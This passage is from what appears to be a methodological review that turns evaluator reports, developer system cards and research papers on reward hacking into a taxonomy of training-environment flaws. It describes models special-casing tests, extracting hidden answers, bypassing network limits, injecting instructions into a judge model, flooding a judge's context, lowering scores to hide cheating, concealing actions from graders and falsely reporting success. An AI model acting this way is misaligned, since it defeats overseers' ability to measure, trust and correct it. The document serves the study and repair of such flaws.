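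This figure can't be compared directly with o3's 0.7 percent on HCAST, which is a share of all runs. Suppose a model appears to pass 25 of 100 long tasks and cheats on four of those 25. Cheating then accounts for 16 percent of the apparent successes but 4 percent of the runs, and any failed attempts to cheat among the other 75 aren't counted. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* mentions the 16 percent alongside METR's 44 documented incidents of overreach or deception, but those incidents are a catalog and don't provide a rate.

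The highest rate comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version. The figure covers one model on an unfinished benchmark and includes failed hacks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) attributes such high rates to very difficult or impossible tasks, and uses this to explain why developers report much less cheating in their system cards. EvilGenie's results fit that explanation, since hard-coding was far more common on the nine problems whose visible tests rejected valid answers.

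80,000 Hours also describes several of the exploits. An agent that had to recreate a program from scratch tried to make its version run the original in the background and return the original's answers. This exploit requires access to the original program. In another task, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use the older model GPT-3.5, but its account had run out of credit. It noted that the scoring checked only the outputs, and used a free model it had found online. The scoring code was flawed because it couldn't identify which model had produced the answers. The empty account was also a fault in the environment, but it gave the agent a reason to cheat rather than a way to do it.

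In a third case, a model that had obtained the answer key made its answer worse on purpose, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. A search for anomalously high scores, like METR's on RE-Bench, would miss this kind of hack.

### How cheating changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that METR estimates a model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In both tasks, the designers had hidden the material but left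 it accessible.

METR's estimate depended mainly on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so results on the longest tasks have a large influence. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and here that raised the estimate to about 24 times the standard one.

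Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It probably also biases the estimate upwards. If a model cheats more often on tasks it finds difficult, the remaining runs will be disproportionately those it could complete honestly.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This matters for a taxonomy because an evaluator's capability score may already reflect a decision about how to treat cheating, and a reader who sees only "11.3 hours" can't tell which hacks the model used.

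### Reports from government institutes and other evaluators

In December 2025, CAISI published rates of successful cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, divides the cases into two types. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and in grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, 0.3 percent of logs contained a success that came from looking up the answer online. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.1 percent for contamination and 0.2 percent for grader gaming. These percentages rest on very few cases; the Cybench figure comes from four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

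The cheating rate was 4.8 percent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability to affect a server in some way, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed one server by sending it endless random data. The scoring code checked whether the server had gone down but not why. CAISI found that several models had discovered unintended solutions to the same few tasks. This is good evidence that the fault lay in those tasks rather than in one model's habits, and an evaluator can see this pattern only by running many models on the same tasks.

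Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, some in most of their runs. No guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. Cases like this are useful because they show a defence working against an exploit that models attempt.

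The UK's AISI published its own results in July 2026, counting attempts to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how its researchers used a model to review transcripts of cybersecurity tasks, in which agents may hack a target but only within set rules. Every model they tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

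Each of these rates has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so chance may explain the differences among the OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between Sol and Mythos Preview. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed cases. AISI found no clear trend with capability. It describes agents searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

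AISI's results also make models' own accounts weaker evidence of intent. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. METR got a consistent answer from o3 on one task, but a coder shouldn't expect that to hold for other tasks or models.

Two further reports define misconduct more broadly. The security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports misconduct rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The tracker counts crossing a forbidden boundary as well as tampering with the scoring. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. The flaw is a missing restriction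 on what the agent can delete, not a weakness in the scoring.

A low rate like Astra's is not necessarily reassuring. In its evaluation of Sol, METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the evaluator Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about as many. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Similar conduct therefore occurs in ordinary work, but most ordinary work has no fixed scoring code, so these cases show little about flaws in verifiers.

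### How to read an evaluator's report

The first thing to check in an evaluator's report is its definition of cheating, because definitions differ. METR's definition in the Sol evaluation covers a model that improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. AISI's covers any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that a model takes as a shortcut to a goal. CAISI's requires the model to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement. A failed attempt to attack the wrong server would count as cheating under AISI's definition but not under CAISI's.

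The next step is to find each percentage's denominator. The table below shows what the main percentages measure and whether they include failed attempts, which can matter as much as the denominator.

| Evaluator and test | Rate | Share of what | Failed attempts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | all runs | yes |
| METR, longest tasks | at least 16% | apparently successful runs | no |
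| METR, quoted by Rogero, Opus 4.6 on early MirrorCode | about 80% | all attempts at the tasks | yes |
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | 0.3% | all logs | no |
| AISI, in The Decoder, cybersecurity tasks | 7.8–14.1% | all runs of each model | yes |
| Kouremetis, original prompt | 37.1% | passes | no |

Kouremetis compares his cheating rate of 37.1 percent with CAISI's 0.3 percent and says the problem is an order of magnitude worse than earlier audits suggested. But his figure is a share of passes, while CAISI's is a share of all logs. The models he tested passed 41.5 percent of runs on average, and 26.1 percent without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4 percent of all runs. That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate, but the two studies also tested different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheating CAISI missed.

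The detection method determines which cases can be counted. A search for high scores misses failed hacks and models that lower their own scores, while a model reading transcripts can overlook something as obvious as a changed clock. It helps to know whether people checked the flagged runs to remove false alarms. It also helps to know whether anyone read a sample of the unflagged runs, since that is the only way to learn what the search missed.

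The next step is to check what the prompt prohibited and what the model could see and do, including whether it could read the scoring code, reach the internet or find the hidden tests. Without these details, a coder can record the exploit but can't identify the flaw, and has to leave it blank.

This procedure is hard to apply to the programming-contest runs in which the agent tried to read answers that weren't there. METR counted them as reward hacking but conceded that it was unclear whether they were really cheating. Under CAISI's definition they would not count, because the agent didn't solve anything by looking. They also would not fit METR's own later wording if "improves" means the score has to go up. Under AISI's definition, the verdict depends on whether the task's rules prohibited access to the answers.

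A case from AISI looks similar but is easier to decide. AISI had misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. This attempt also failed, but the model went well outside the task's scope. By contrast, an agent that opens a file it believes came with the task may only be mistaken about what it has been given.

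For the contest runs, a coder can record an attempt to read answers, a failed outcome and no known flaw. The runs then count as attempts but not as flaws. The transcript may also show that the agent thought the answers were there for it to use, which would be a reason to remove the run from the count of attempts.

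## Using developers' accounts of hacking during training

For anyone studying training environments, developers' accounts matter more than any other source, because developers can watch a hack while training is still making it more common, whereas outside evaluators test a model after training has ended. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Seven fail honestly, and one passes by tampering with the tests. A common form of reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to how far each attempt's score is from the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.125 and the hack is 0.875 above it, so training makes the hack more likely. If the other seven attempts had passed honestly, the hack would have scored the same as the average, and training would not have favoured it.

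Hacking increases a model's reward most on tasks the model can seldom solve honestly, especially tasks with faulty tests that no correct solution can pass. Only the developer knows which of its tasks are like this, how often the model tried to hack them at each stage of training, and whether the hacks earned reward. Developers publish parts of this information in system cards and research papers.

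### Special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic's cards have covered reward hacking since February 2025, when the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described special-casing, a form of hard-coding in which the model's code recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected values. Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic published rates for all three models:

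| Where Anthropic measured hacking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Hack-prone problems, by classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hack-prone problems, by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, plain prompt | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, prompt against hacking | 80% | 19% | 7% |

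Only the top two rows give hacking rates from the training environments. The rates come from classifiers (automated systems that label an attempt as a hack or not) in two environments that the card does not describe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in 54 percent of attempts in one and 4 percent in the other. That gap is wider than the gap between any two models in the same environment, so the rates depend heavily on which environments Anthropic chose to track.

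The hack-prone problems also come from the training distribution, but Anthropic picked them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to hack on them. This choice probably exaggerates the improvement, because a new model that hacked just as often overall, but on different problems, would still look better on a set built from its predecessor's failures.

The classifier and the hidden tests also give different hack counts on these problems. The hidden tests check a solution on cases the model has not seen, so they flag code that fits only the visible tests, but they also flag honest mistakes. The classifier found nearly twice as many hacks as the hidden tests did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer for Opus 4.

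Anthropic built the impossible tasks separately from training, each with an undisclosed bug in a test or a missing dependency. In one, the model had to write a function that computes integrals, and the last of four tests expected 0.152621 where the right answer is about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, saw the last test fail, and then special-cased all four tests. Opus 4 special-cased only the faulty test and told the user about it. When prompted to report incorrect tests, Opus 4 kept the correct solution and explained the error.

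Anyone citing the bottom row should note the card's revision date, because Anthropic corrected the figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in September 2025. They were first published as 5 percent and 10 percent, respectively. The table's caption still matches the old numbers, with the prompt cutting Opus 4's hacking more than ninefold and Opus 4 ahead of Sonnet 4 on this test. With the corrected numbers, the reduction is less than threefold and Sonnet 4 is ahead. The card's headline figure, an average fall of 67 percent for Opus 4, probably predates the correction too, because averaging the six corrected rates gives a fall of about 61 percent.

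Anthropic also sorts the hacks it studied while training these models into kinds of exploit, including hard-coding expected values, using overly permissive tests or special wrapper objects, and detecting that a test is running. At least two of the card's examples share a flaw, which is that the tests themselves were faulty. In one, the tests contradicted the written requirements for a text display, so Opus 4 returned an object holding content prepared for the test. In the other, a test demanded an error for the valid version number 2.3.4.5. Opus 4 inspected the chain of functions that had called its code and raised the error only if that test was among them. In METR's kernel task, o3 searched the same kind of chain for an answer held in memory. A taxonomy of exploits would therefore group the version-number hack with o3's, while a taxonomy of flaws would group it with the text-display hack.

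Anthropic's repairs fit this reading. Besides making its environments harder to hack, it changed their instructions to agree better with what the scoring rewarded.

### Reviews of training transcripts

Anthropic reports in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 hacked on none of the hack-prone problems, so these problems no longer distinguished its best models. On the impossible tasks with a plain prompt, Opus 4.5 hacked 55 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 hacked 50 percent of the time, about as often as Opus 4 had.

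Both results can be right. Anthropic had checked that the hack-prone problems have honest solutions, so a more capable model has less need to cheat on them, and Anthropic had also been working to remove this behaviour from training. Neither greater capability nor that work helps much on a task that has no honest solution. The zero therefore shows that the models stopped hacking on one set of solvable problems, but it is weak evidence of what they do when a training environment is broken.

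The Opus 4.6 card also describes a review of training transcripts, which Anthropic conducted much as it later did for Mythos Preview, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing and rating the summaries. The behaviours listed include false claims about what a tool had returned, invented stock prices, and announcements that a program was finished when only some tests had passed. The card gives no rates, and for most of the behaviours it does not state whether they raised the score, so a coder cannot tell which were reward hacks. Anthropic cautions that these behaviours were still changing during training and do not directly describe the final model.

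The equivalent review for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, includes rates. Besides attempts to get around network restrictions, Anthropic's tools flagged a broader pattern in about 0.2 percent of training episodes. In these, the model met an obstacle and gained more access than it was supposed to have. It reached a command line from a restricted graphical interface, injected commands through its tools' arguments, and recovered information deliberately hidden from it. Prompts telling models to avoid such actions did not always work. The three behaviours exploit different weaknesses, but the card gives only their combined rate.

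In May 2026, Anthropic found that in roughly 0.1 percent of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. In one form, the task stated a baseline score, and the model tried candidate formulas until one reproduced that score, then optimised for that formula. The flaw is that a published baseline can reveal how the scoring works. In another form, the model submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because it expected the grader to accept it. The 0.1 percent is not a rate of hacking, because it also includes episodes in which the model only wondered whether the task was a trap.

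Counting the times a model mentions graders in its written reasoning can miss some of its thinking about them. In a few of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found signs inside the network that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score it, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one episode, the model was working out how to hide actions from the grader.

### Hacks in other parts of a card

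A coder who reads only the section on training will miss some of the best-described cases. The chapter on dangerous capabilities describes two hacks by Mythos Preview that Anthropic had not seen before in those evaluations. In a task that measured how much it could speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, so the timed call did only a lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the test data used by the grader and trained its forecasting model on them. Both descriptions show the flaw in the task. The timer covered only part of the program in the first, and the model could read the test data in the second.

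A third case comes from a list of ways the model falls short of human researchers. A user asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster, and it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. The card does not call this reward hacking, but a verifier that keeps the best of many noisy timings would reward it.

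Anthropic found more cases by monitoring use inside the company. The Opus 4.8 card describes a set-up in which a judging model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and told Opus 4.8 to keep working if tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the judge was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the text the judge read. An earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to manipulate a judging model more directly. After the judge had rejected its work several times, partly because of an error in the surrounding software, it inserted instructions to the judge in that work. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such instances.

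None of these cases comes from a training episode, so a coder should enter them with "evaluation" or "internal use" as the setting.

### Why the rates do not form a series

The table below collects what Anthropic counted in training itself.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Rate | Share of what | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | hard-coding and similar hacks | 54% and 4% | attempts in two chosen environments | classifiers |
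| Claude Opus 4 | hard-coding and similar hacks | 15% and 2% | attempts in the same two environments | classifiers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a list of concerning behaviours | none given | – | summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview | attempts to bypass network limits | 0.05% | all training episodes | summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Mythos Preview | gaining extra access when blocked | 0.2% | all training episodes | summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 |
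| Claude Opus 4.8 | speculation about graders | 0.1% | all training episodes | summaries by Claude Opus 4.7 |

Only the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 can be compared like for like, so the several-hundredfold drop in the table between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that hacking fell by that much. The early rates come from environments that Anthropic had chosen to track, while the later ones cover all episodes, including those with no opportunity to hack. The behaviour counted and the model doing the summarising also changed from card to card.

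Reported rates depend heavily on which episodes are counted. According to Digital Applied (2026), which sells AI services, the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of hacking, with 6 percent "actively exploitative". The 24 percent is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 0.1 percent, because it covers only the riskiest environments and includes awareness that the model never wrote down. Digital Applied's summary does not make clear whether the 6 percent is a share of all these episodes or of the 24 percent.

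The impossible coding tasks may also have changed between system cards, although they look like a steadier measure. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that the Opus 4.6 card introduced this evaluation, but the Claude 4 card already included one with the same design and nearly the same prompt against hacking. Either Anthropic rebuilt the test in between or the later description is imprecise. If Anthropic rebuilt it, the results for Claude 4 and Opus 4.6 are not comparable.

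The Mythos Preview card shows the model's results only as a chart, and the text says that it hacked less than all of Anthropic's previous models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives rates of 37.5 percent with a plain prompt and 20.0 percent with the prompt against hacking, compared with 45.0 and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6's own card gives 50 and 23 percent. If the summary's figures are right, Opus 4.6's rate with the prompt against hacking rose by more than 14 points between the two cards, which is more than the difference between many pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 30 percent with a plain prompt in the Opus 4.6 card, below the summary's figure for Mythos Preview, so the statement about all previous models can hold only if the test had changed or Haiku was not in the comparison. A coder should therefore not combine Mythos Preview's numbers with the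 earlier ones. The Opus 4.8 card has no section on impossible coding tasks, so the series stops there.

The names of behaviours also change. When Opus 4.6 could not find an email that a user wanted it to forward, it sometimes invented one and sent it, which Anthropic called over-eagerness. Two months later, in the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same example to illustrate hacking in an updated version of the test. The May card for Opus 4.8 returns to "overeager". A search for "hacking" would therefore find the behaviour in only the second of these three cards.

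The system card for the newest models in the series, announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), raises a further difficulty for separate tests, because a model's sense of being tested may affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's finding that in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card does not show in which direction this awareness changes behaviour.

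*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment using a task built to tempt models to cheat. When peralice added a line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in a separate test of Fable 5.2 may only mean that the model recognised the test. Counts from training episodes are less exposed to this problem because the training environment is itself the object of study.

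### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's system cards contain evidence of hacking but are hard to compare with Anthropic's. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Opus 5.5 as evidence that recent models reward hack. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged deception in 2.1 percent of the model's responses, compared with 4.8 percent for o3. Those responses came from conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and the deception flagged includes conduct that no verifier scored, so these figures are not rates of hacking during training.

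Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's for Llama 4 and xAI's for Grok 4, all from 2025, report capability and safety tests but don't mention hacking during training. All three models now have successors, so a coder has to check the card for the specific model being coded. If that card doesn't mention hacking during training either, the right entry is "not reported", because a zero would imply that the developer had reported finding none.

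The Chinese developer Alibaba discloses more than these three in its technical report for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026). The model trained on real software repositories with known fixes, and Alibaba's Qwen team had removed the remote links, branches and tags that could lead the model to those fixes. As training went on, the model learned to reconnect to GitHub, the site that hosts the repositories, and fetch the fixes with ordinary commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a tool for network access.

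That account is unusually useful for a taxonomy of flaws because it covers a repair, the new exploit that followed, and a second repair. Removing the history blocked one way of getting the answer but left network access open. Mythos Preview's downloads followed the same pattern in a different company's environments, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to either company.

### Research papers as a second kind of disclosure

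A research paper usually isolates one phenomenon and often describes the environment in more detail than a system card does. But the researchers may have altered the training to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, so a reader has to check for this before treating the behaviour as one that arose naturally.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes hacks that appeared while OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. Two of them worked across many tasks. In one, the model ended the program with a success code before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a signal that made the testing software skip the tests. Both hacks worked because the verifier did not count tests that never ran as failures.

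The researchers found these hacks by having another model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought, where the trained model often wrote its plan openly. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the hacks when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60 percent when it read only the actions. When the researchers penalised the trained model for reasoning about hacks, it eventually learned to keep hacking without writing down its intention.

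This result makes later cards harder to compare, because if training discourages a model from writing about hacks, a detector that relies on written reasoning will find fewer of them even if hacking is as common as before. Anthropic disclosed that it had inadvertently applied some training incentives to the reasoning text of Mythos Preview and other recent models, and how much this affected its reviews is unknown. Hu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting a model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments this also prevented hacks that the monitor missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

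Anthropic's main research disclosure on hacking during training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), combines real training environments with hacks taught to the model in advance. MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about specific hacks, through documents in its training data or through its prompt. The hacks included ending the program early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a file that makes the testing software report every test as passed. The researchers then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to use the hacks and went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging research code.

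In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the flaws were natural, but the model was taught how to exploit them. In the impossible coding tasks, Anthropic planted the flaw, but nobody taught the model the hack. In Baker and colleagues' work and the Qwen team's, neither the flaw nor the exploit was planted. A single "natural or elicited" column cannot record these combinations, so a coder needs one entry for the origin of the flaw and another for the origin of the exploit. Coded this way, MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper is sound evidence that Anthropic's production environments contained these flaws, but not of how often an untaught model would have found them. Anthropic's 2026 "Hacker-Opus" experiment also belongs among the elicited cases, and its hacks should not enter any estimate of natural frequency.

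Nearly all of these disclosures concern code. In April 2026, however, OpenAI traced some models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that had given such mentions higher scores. The case fits the definition of reward hacking only loosely, because nothing suggests that the model was trying to exploit anything. It needed no access to files, hidden tests or a network, because the flaw lay entirely in the reward model's scoring, as with the learned reward models in Krakovna's list. The habit was also odd enough for people to notice. A reward model that gave slightly higher scores to longer sentences or a more confident tone would be much harder to spot.

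### Turning one passage into data

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card spends only a few sentences on network restrictions, but they give more information than most cards do.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | reinforcement learning, one model | stated |
| Exploit | got around network limits and downloaded data that shortened the task | stated |
| Purpose | completing the task, in every case observed | stated |
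| Detection | model-written summaries, then review by researchers | stated |
| Frequency | attempts in about 0.05% of episodes, successes in about 0.01% | stated, for detected cases |
| Origin of the exploit | natural | inferred |
| Flaw 1 | some network limits could be bypassed | follows from the successes |
| Flaw 2 | useful data were available outside the environment | follows from the successes |
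| Reward earned | probably | inferred |
| Technical cause of flaw 1 | unknown | – |
| Number of environments affected | unknown | – |
| Repair | unknown | – |

Anthropic does not describe every prompt used in training, so readers can only infer the exploit's origin. However, Anthropic contrasts these episodes with an incident in its behavioural audit that involved the same technique, where another model explicitly asked Mythos Preview to find such a bypass. The contrast implies that nobody had asked for one in training.

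Anthropic calls the behaviour a form of reward hacking and counts some attempts as successful, but the hack may not have earned a reward. An attempt could reach the internet and still fail the task because the data was incomplete or the verifier rejected the result. Anthropic could check the scores in its logs. A coder without the logs should record that the bypass worked and mark its effect on the score as probable.

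The published frequency is a share of all training episodes, so it can understate how often the model attempted a bypass when one was possible and useful. If only 2 percent of episodes took place in environments where that was the case, all the attempts would fall within that 2 percent, and the rate there would be 2.5 percent, fifty times the published figure. Anthropic says the behaviour was rare even in such settings but doesn't give the rate, which is what someone repairing an environment would most want to know. The published percentages also rest on few cases. If the sample held 300,000 transcripts, 0.01 percent of it would be about 30 episodes, and these could have come from 30 environments or from one.

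A coder also cannot add the 0.05 percent to the 0.2 percent of episodes in which the model gained extra access. Anthropic introduces the second figure as part of a broader pattern, so it may already include some or all of the network cases. It is safer to enter the two figures separately and mark the overlap as unknown. The remark that prompts did not always prevent the behaviour also refers to the broader pattern, so it does not show that the model had been told to stay off the network.

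The technical cause is the most important missing detail for classification and the hardest to fill in. The model may have found a permitted website that relayed its requests, an error in the firewall rules, or a tool with more access than its builder realised. Each would need a different fix. The Opus 4.8 card describes attempts to get past a network proxy through mirrors, relays and disguised addresses, but a later model made those attempts, during evaluations. Using them to fill in the entry for Mythos Preview would mean recording a guess as data.

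Other passages make the flaw clear but omit how often it was exploited. In one line of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that the model recovered reference solutions from the version history of repositories and from build caches, which are files left over from earlier runs of a program. Deleting those files before the episode starts would fix the flaw. But the line includes no rate, no count of environments and no indication of whether the recovered solutions earned full marks. A coder can still categorize this case more precisely than the network case, which has a reported frequency but can be classified only as far as "restrictions that did not hold".

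## Sorting the cases into environment flaws

A coder can compare passages as different as these only after putting them into one format. The coder writes a record for each case, merges the records that describe the same event, and only then assigns categories. A coder who categorises before merging will classify some events twice, and may mark a flaw as unknown when another account of the same event explains it.

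### A record for each case

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Sources | every document that describes the case, with its type (paper, system card, evaluator's report, forum post) |
| Dates | when the event happened and when each source appeared |
| System | model and version, with the scaffolding and prompt if known |
| Setting | training, evaluation or real use, and the name of the environment |
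| Origin | whether anyone planted the flaw, and whether a prompt or special training elicited the exploit |
| Exploit | what the model did |
| Flaw | what made the exploit possible, or "unknown" |
| Detection | who or what found the case, and how |
| Success | whether the exploit worked and, separately, whether it raised the score |
| Attempts | how many attempts, out of how many episodes |
| Evidence | a grade from 1 to 4 |
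| Original label | the source's own category |

Grade 1 evidence is a transcript and scoring code that readers can inspect. Grade 2 is an account by the people who ran the system, grade 3 is someone else's summary of such an account, and grade 4 is a report that nobody has checked. Most of Terminal Wrench would get a 1, OpenAI's account of the boat race would get a 2, and the image classifier known only from a Hacker News comment would get a 4.

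Which fields to record for each case depends on how the records will be used. *RH-Detect*, which combines eleven public datasets, records how each example arose, how someone verified it, which model produced it, whether the model was using tools, and a description of the hack if the source gives one. These fields are enough to test whether a detector recognises hacks, but they leave out the environment flaw and the number of attempts, so they are of little help in repairing environments.

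### Merging duplicates

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) cites five documents for a single incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The incident should be one record with five sources, but someone working through the documents separately could enter it five times.

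Merging also combines details that no single source contains. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) shows an agent linking to a reference model instead of fine-tuning one, but not what the scoring code checked. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong forum post, describes what appears to be the same task. The scoring script measures training time and compares the new weights (the numbers a model learns) with baseline weights, so an agent can copy the baseline weights and skip the training. A coder needs both accounts to record the exploit and the flaw.

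Two records are duplicates only if they describe the same runs. Gomez ran eight newer models on nine EvilGenie problems with defective tests. Those runs are new episodes, but Gabor and colleagues had probably already reported the flaws. The rows that RH-Detect repackages from MALT and Terminal Wrench add no episodes or flaws, so a coder who has entered the original datasets should not count them again. If a coder can't tell whether two accounts describe the same run, it is safest to link the records and count the flaw once.

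### How existing schemes divide the cases

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), has the broadest scheme, sorting hacks by where the exploitation takes place. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that raise its score, such as length or flattery. At the representation level, it skips the reasoning a task requires and produces something that looks like the result. At the evaluator level, it exploits the weaknesses of whatever judges its work. At the environment level, it alters the tests, tools or logs that could be used to check its work.

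Wang and colleagues treat scoring as a kind of compression, in which a verifier gives the same score to many different behaviours. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* draws on inductive logic programming, where a hypothesis has to imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. A list of the positive examples meets both conditions without stating any general rule. This suggests that one can describe many flaws precisely by naming two behaviours that the designers would tell apart but the verifier does not.

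The four levels mostly sort exploits. They are useful for first dividing cases from very different kinds of training, including cases with no code. They are too coarse to guide repairs, because the environment level covers rewritten tests, manipulated logs and robots that exploit a camera angle. Wang and colleagues also present the levels as escalating as capability grows. GenProg, a program-repair system that in 2013 deleted the file its score depended on, doesn't fit that order, so the level is a poor guide to how capable a system was.

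TRACE, the dataset that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) present in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, goes to the other extreme, dividing coding hacks into 54 kinds. It groups them by target: the tests, the solution's own code, sources of information, and the running system. These kinds are also exploits rather than environment flaws. Overwriting a test, weakening it and deleting it are three separate kinds, although making the test files read-only would stop all three. "Hardcoded outputs" is a single kind, although the repair depends on whether the model found the expected values in a test file or in its instructions. Some kinds, such as repeating blocks of code instead of writing a loop, are just poor work unless the score rewards them.

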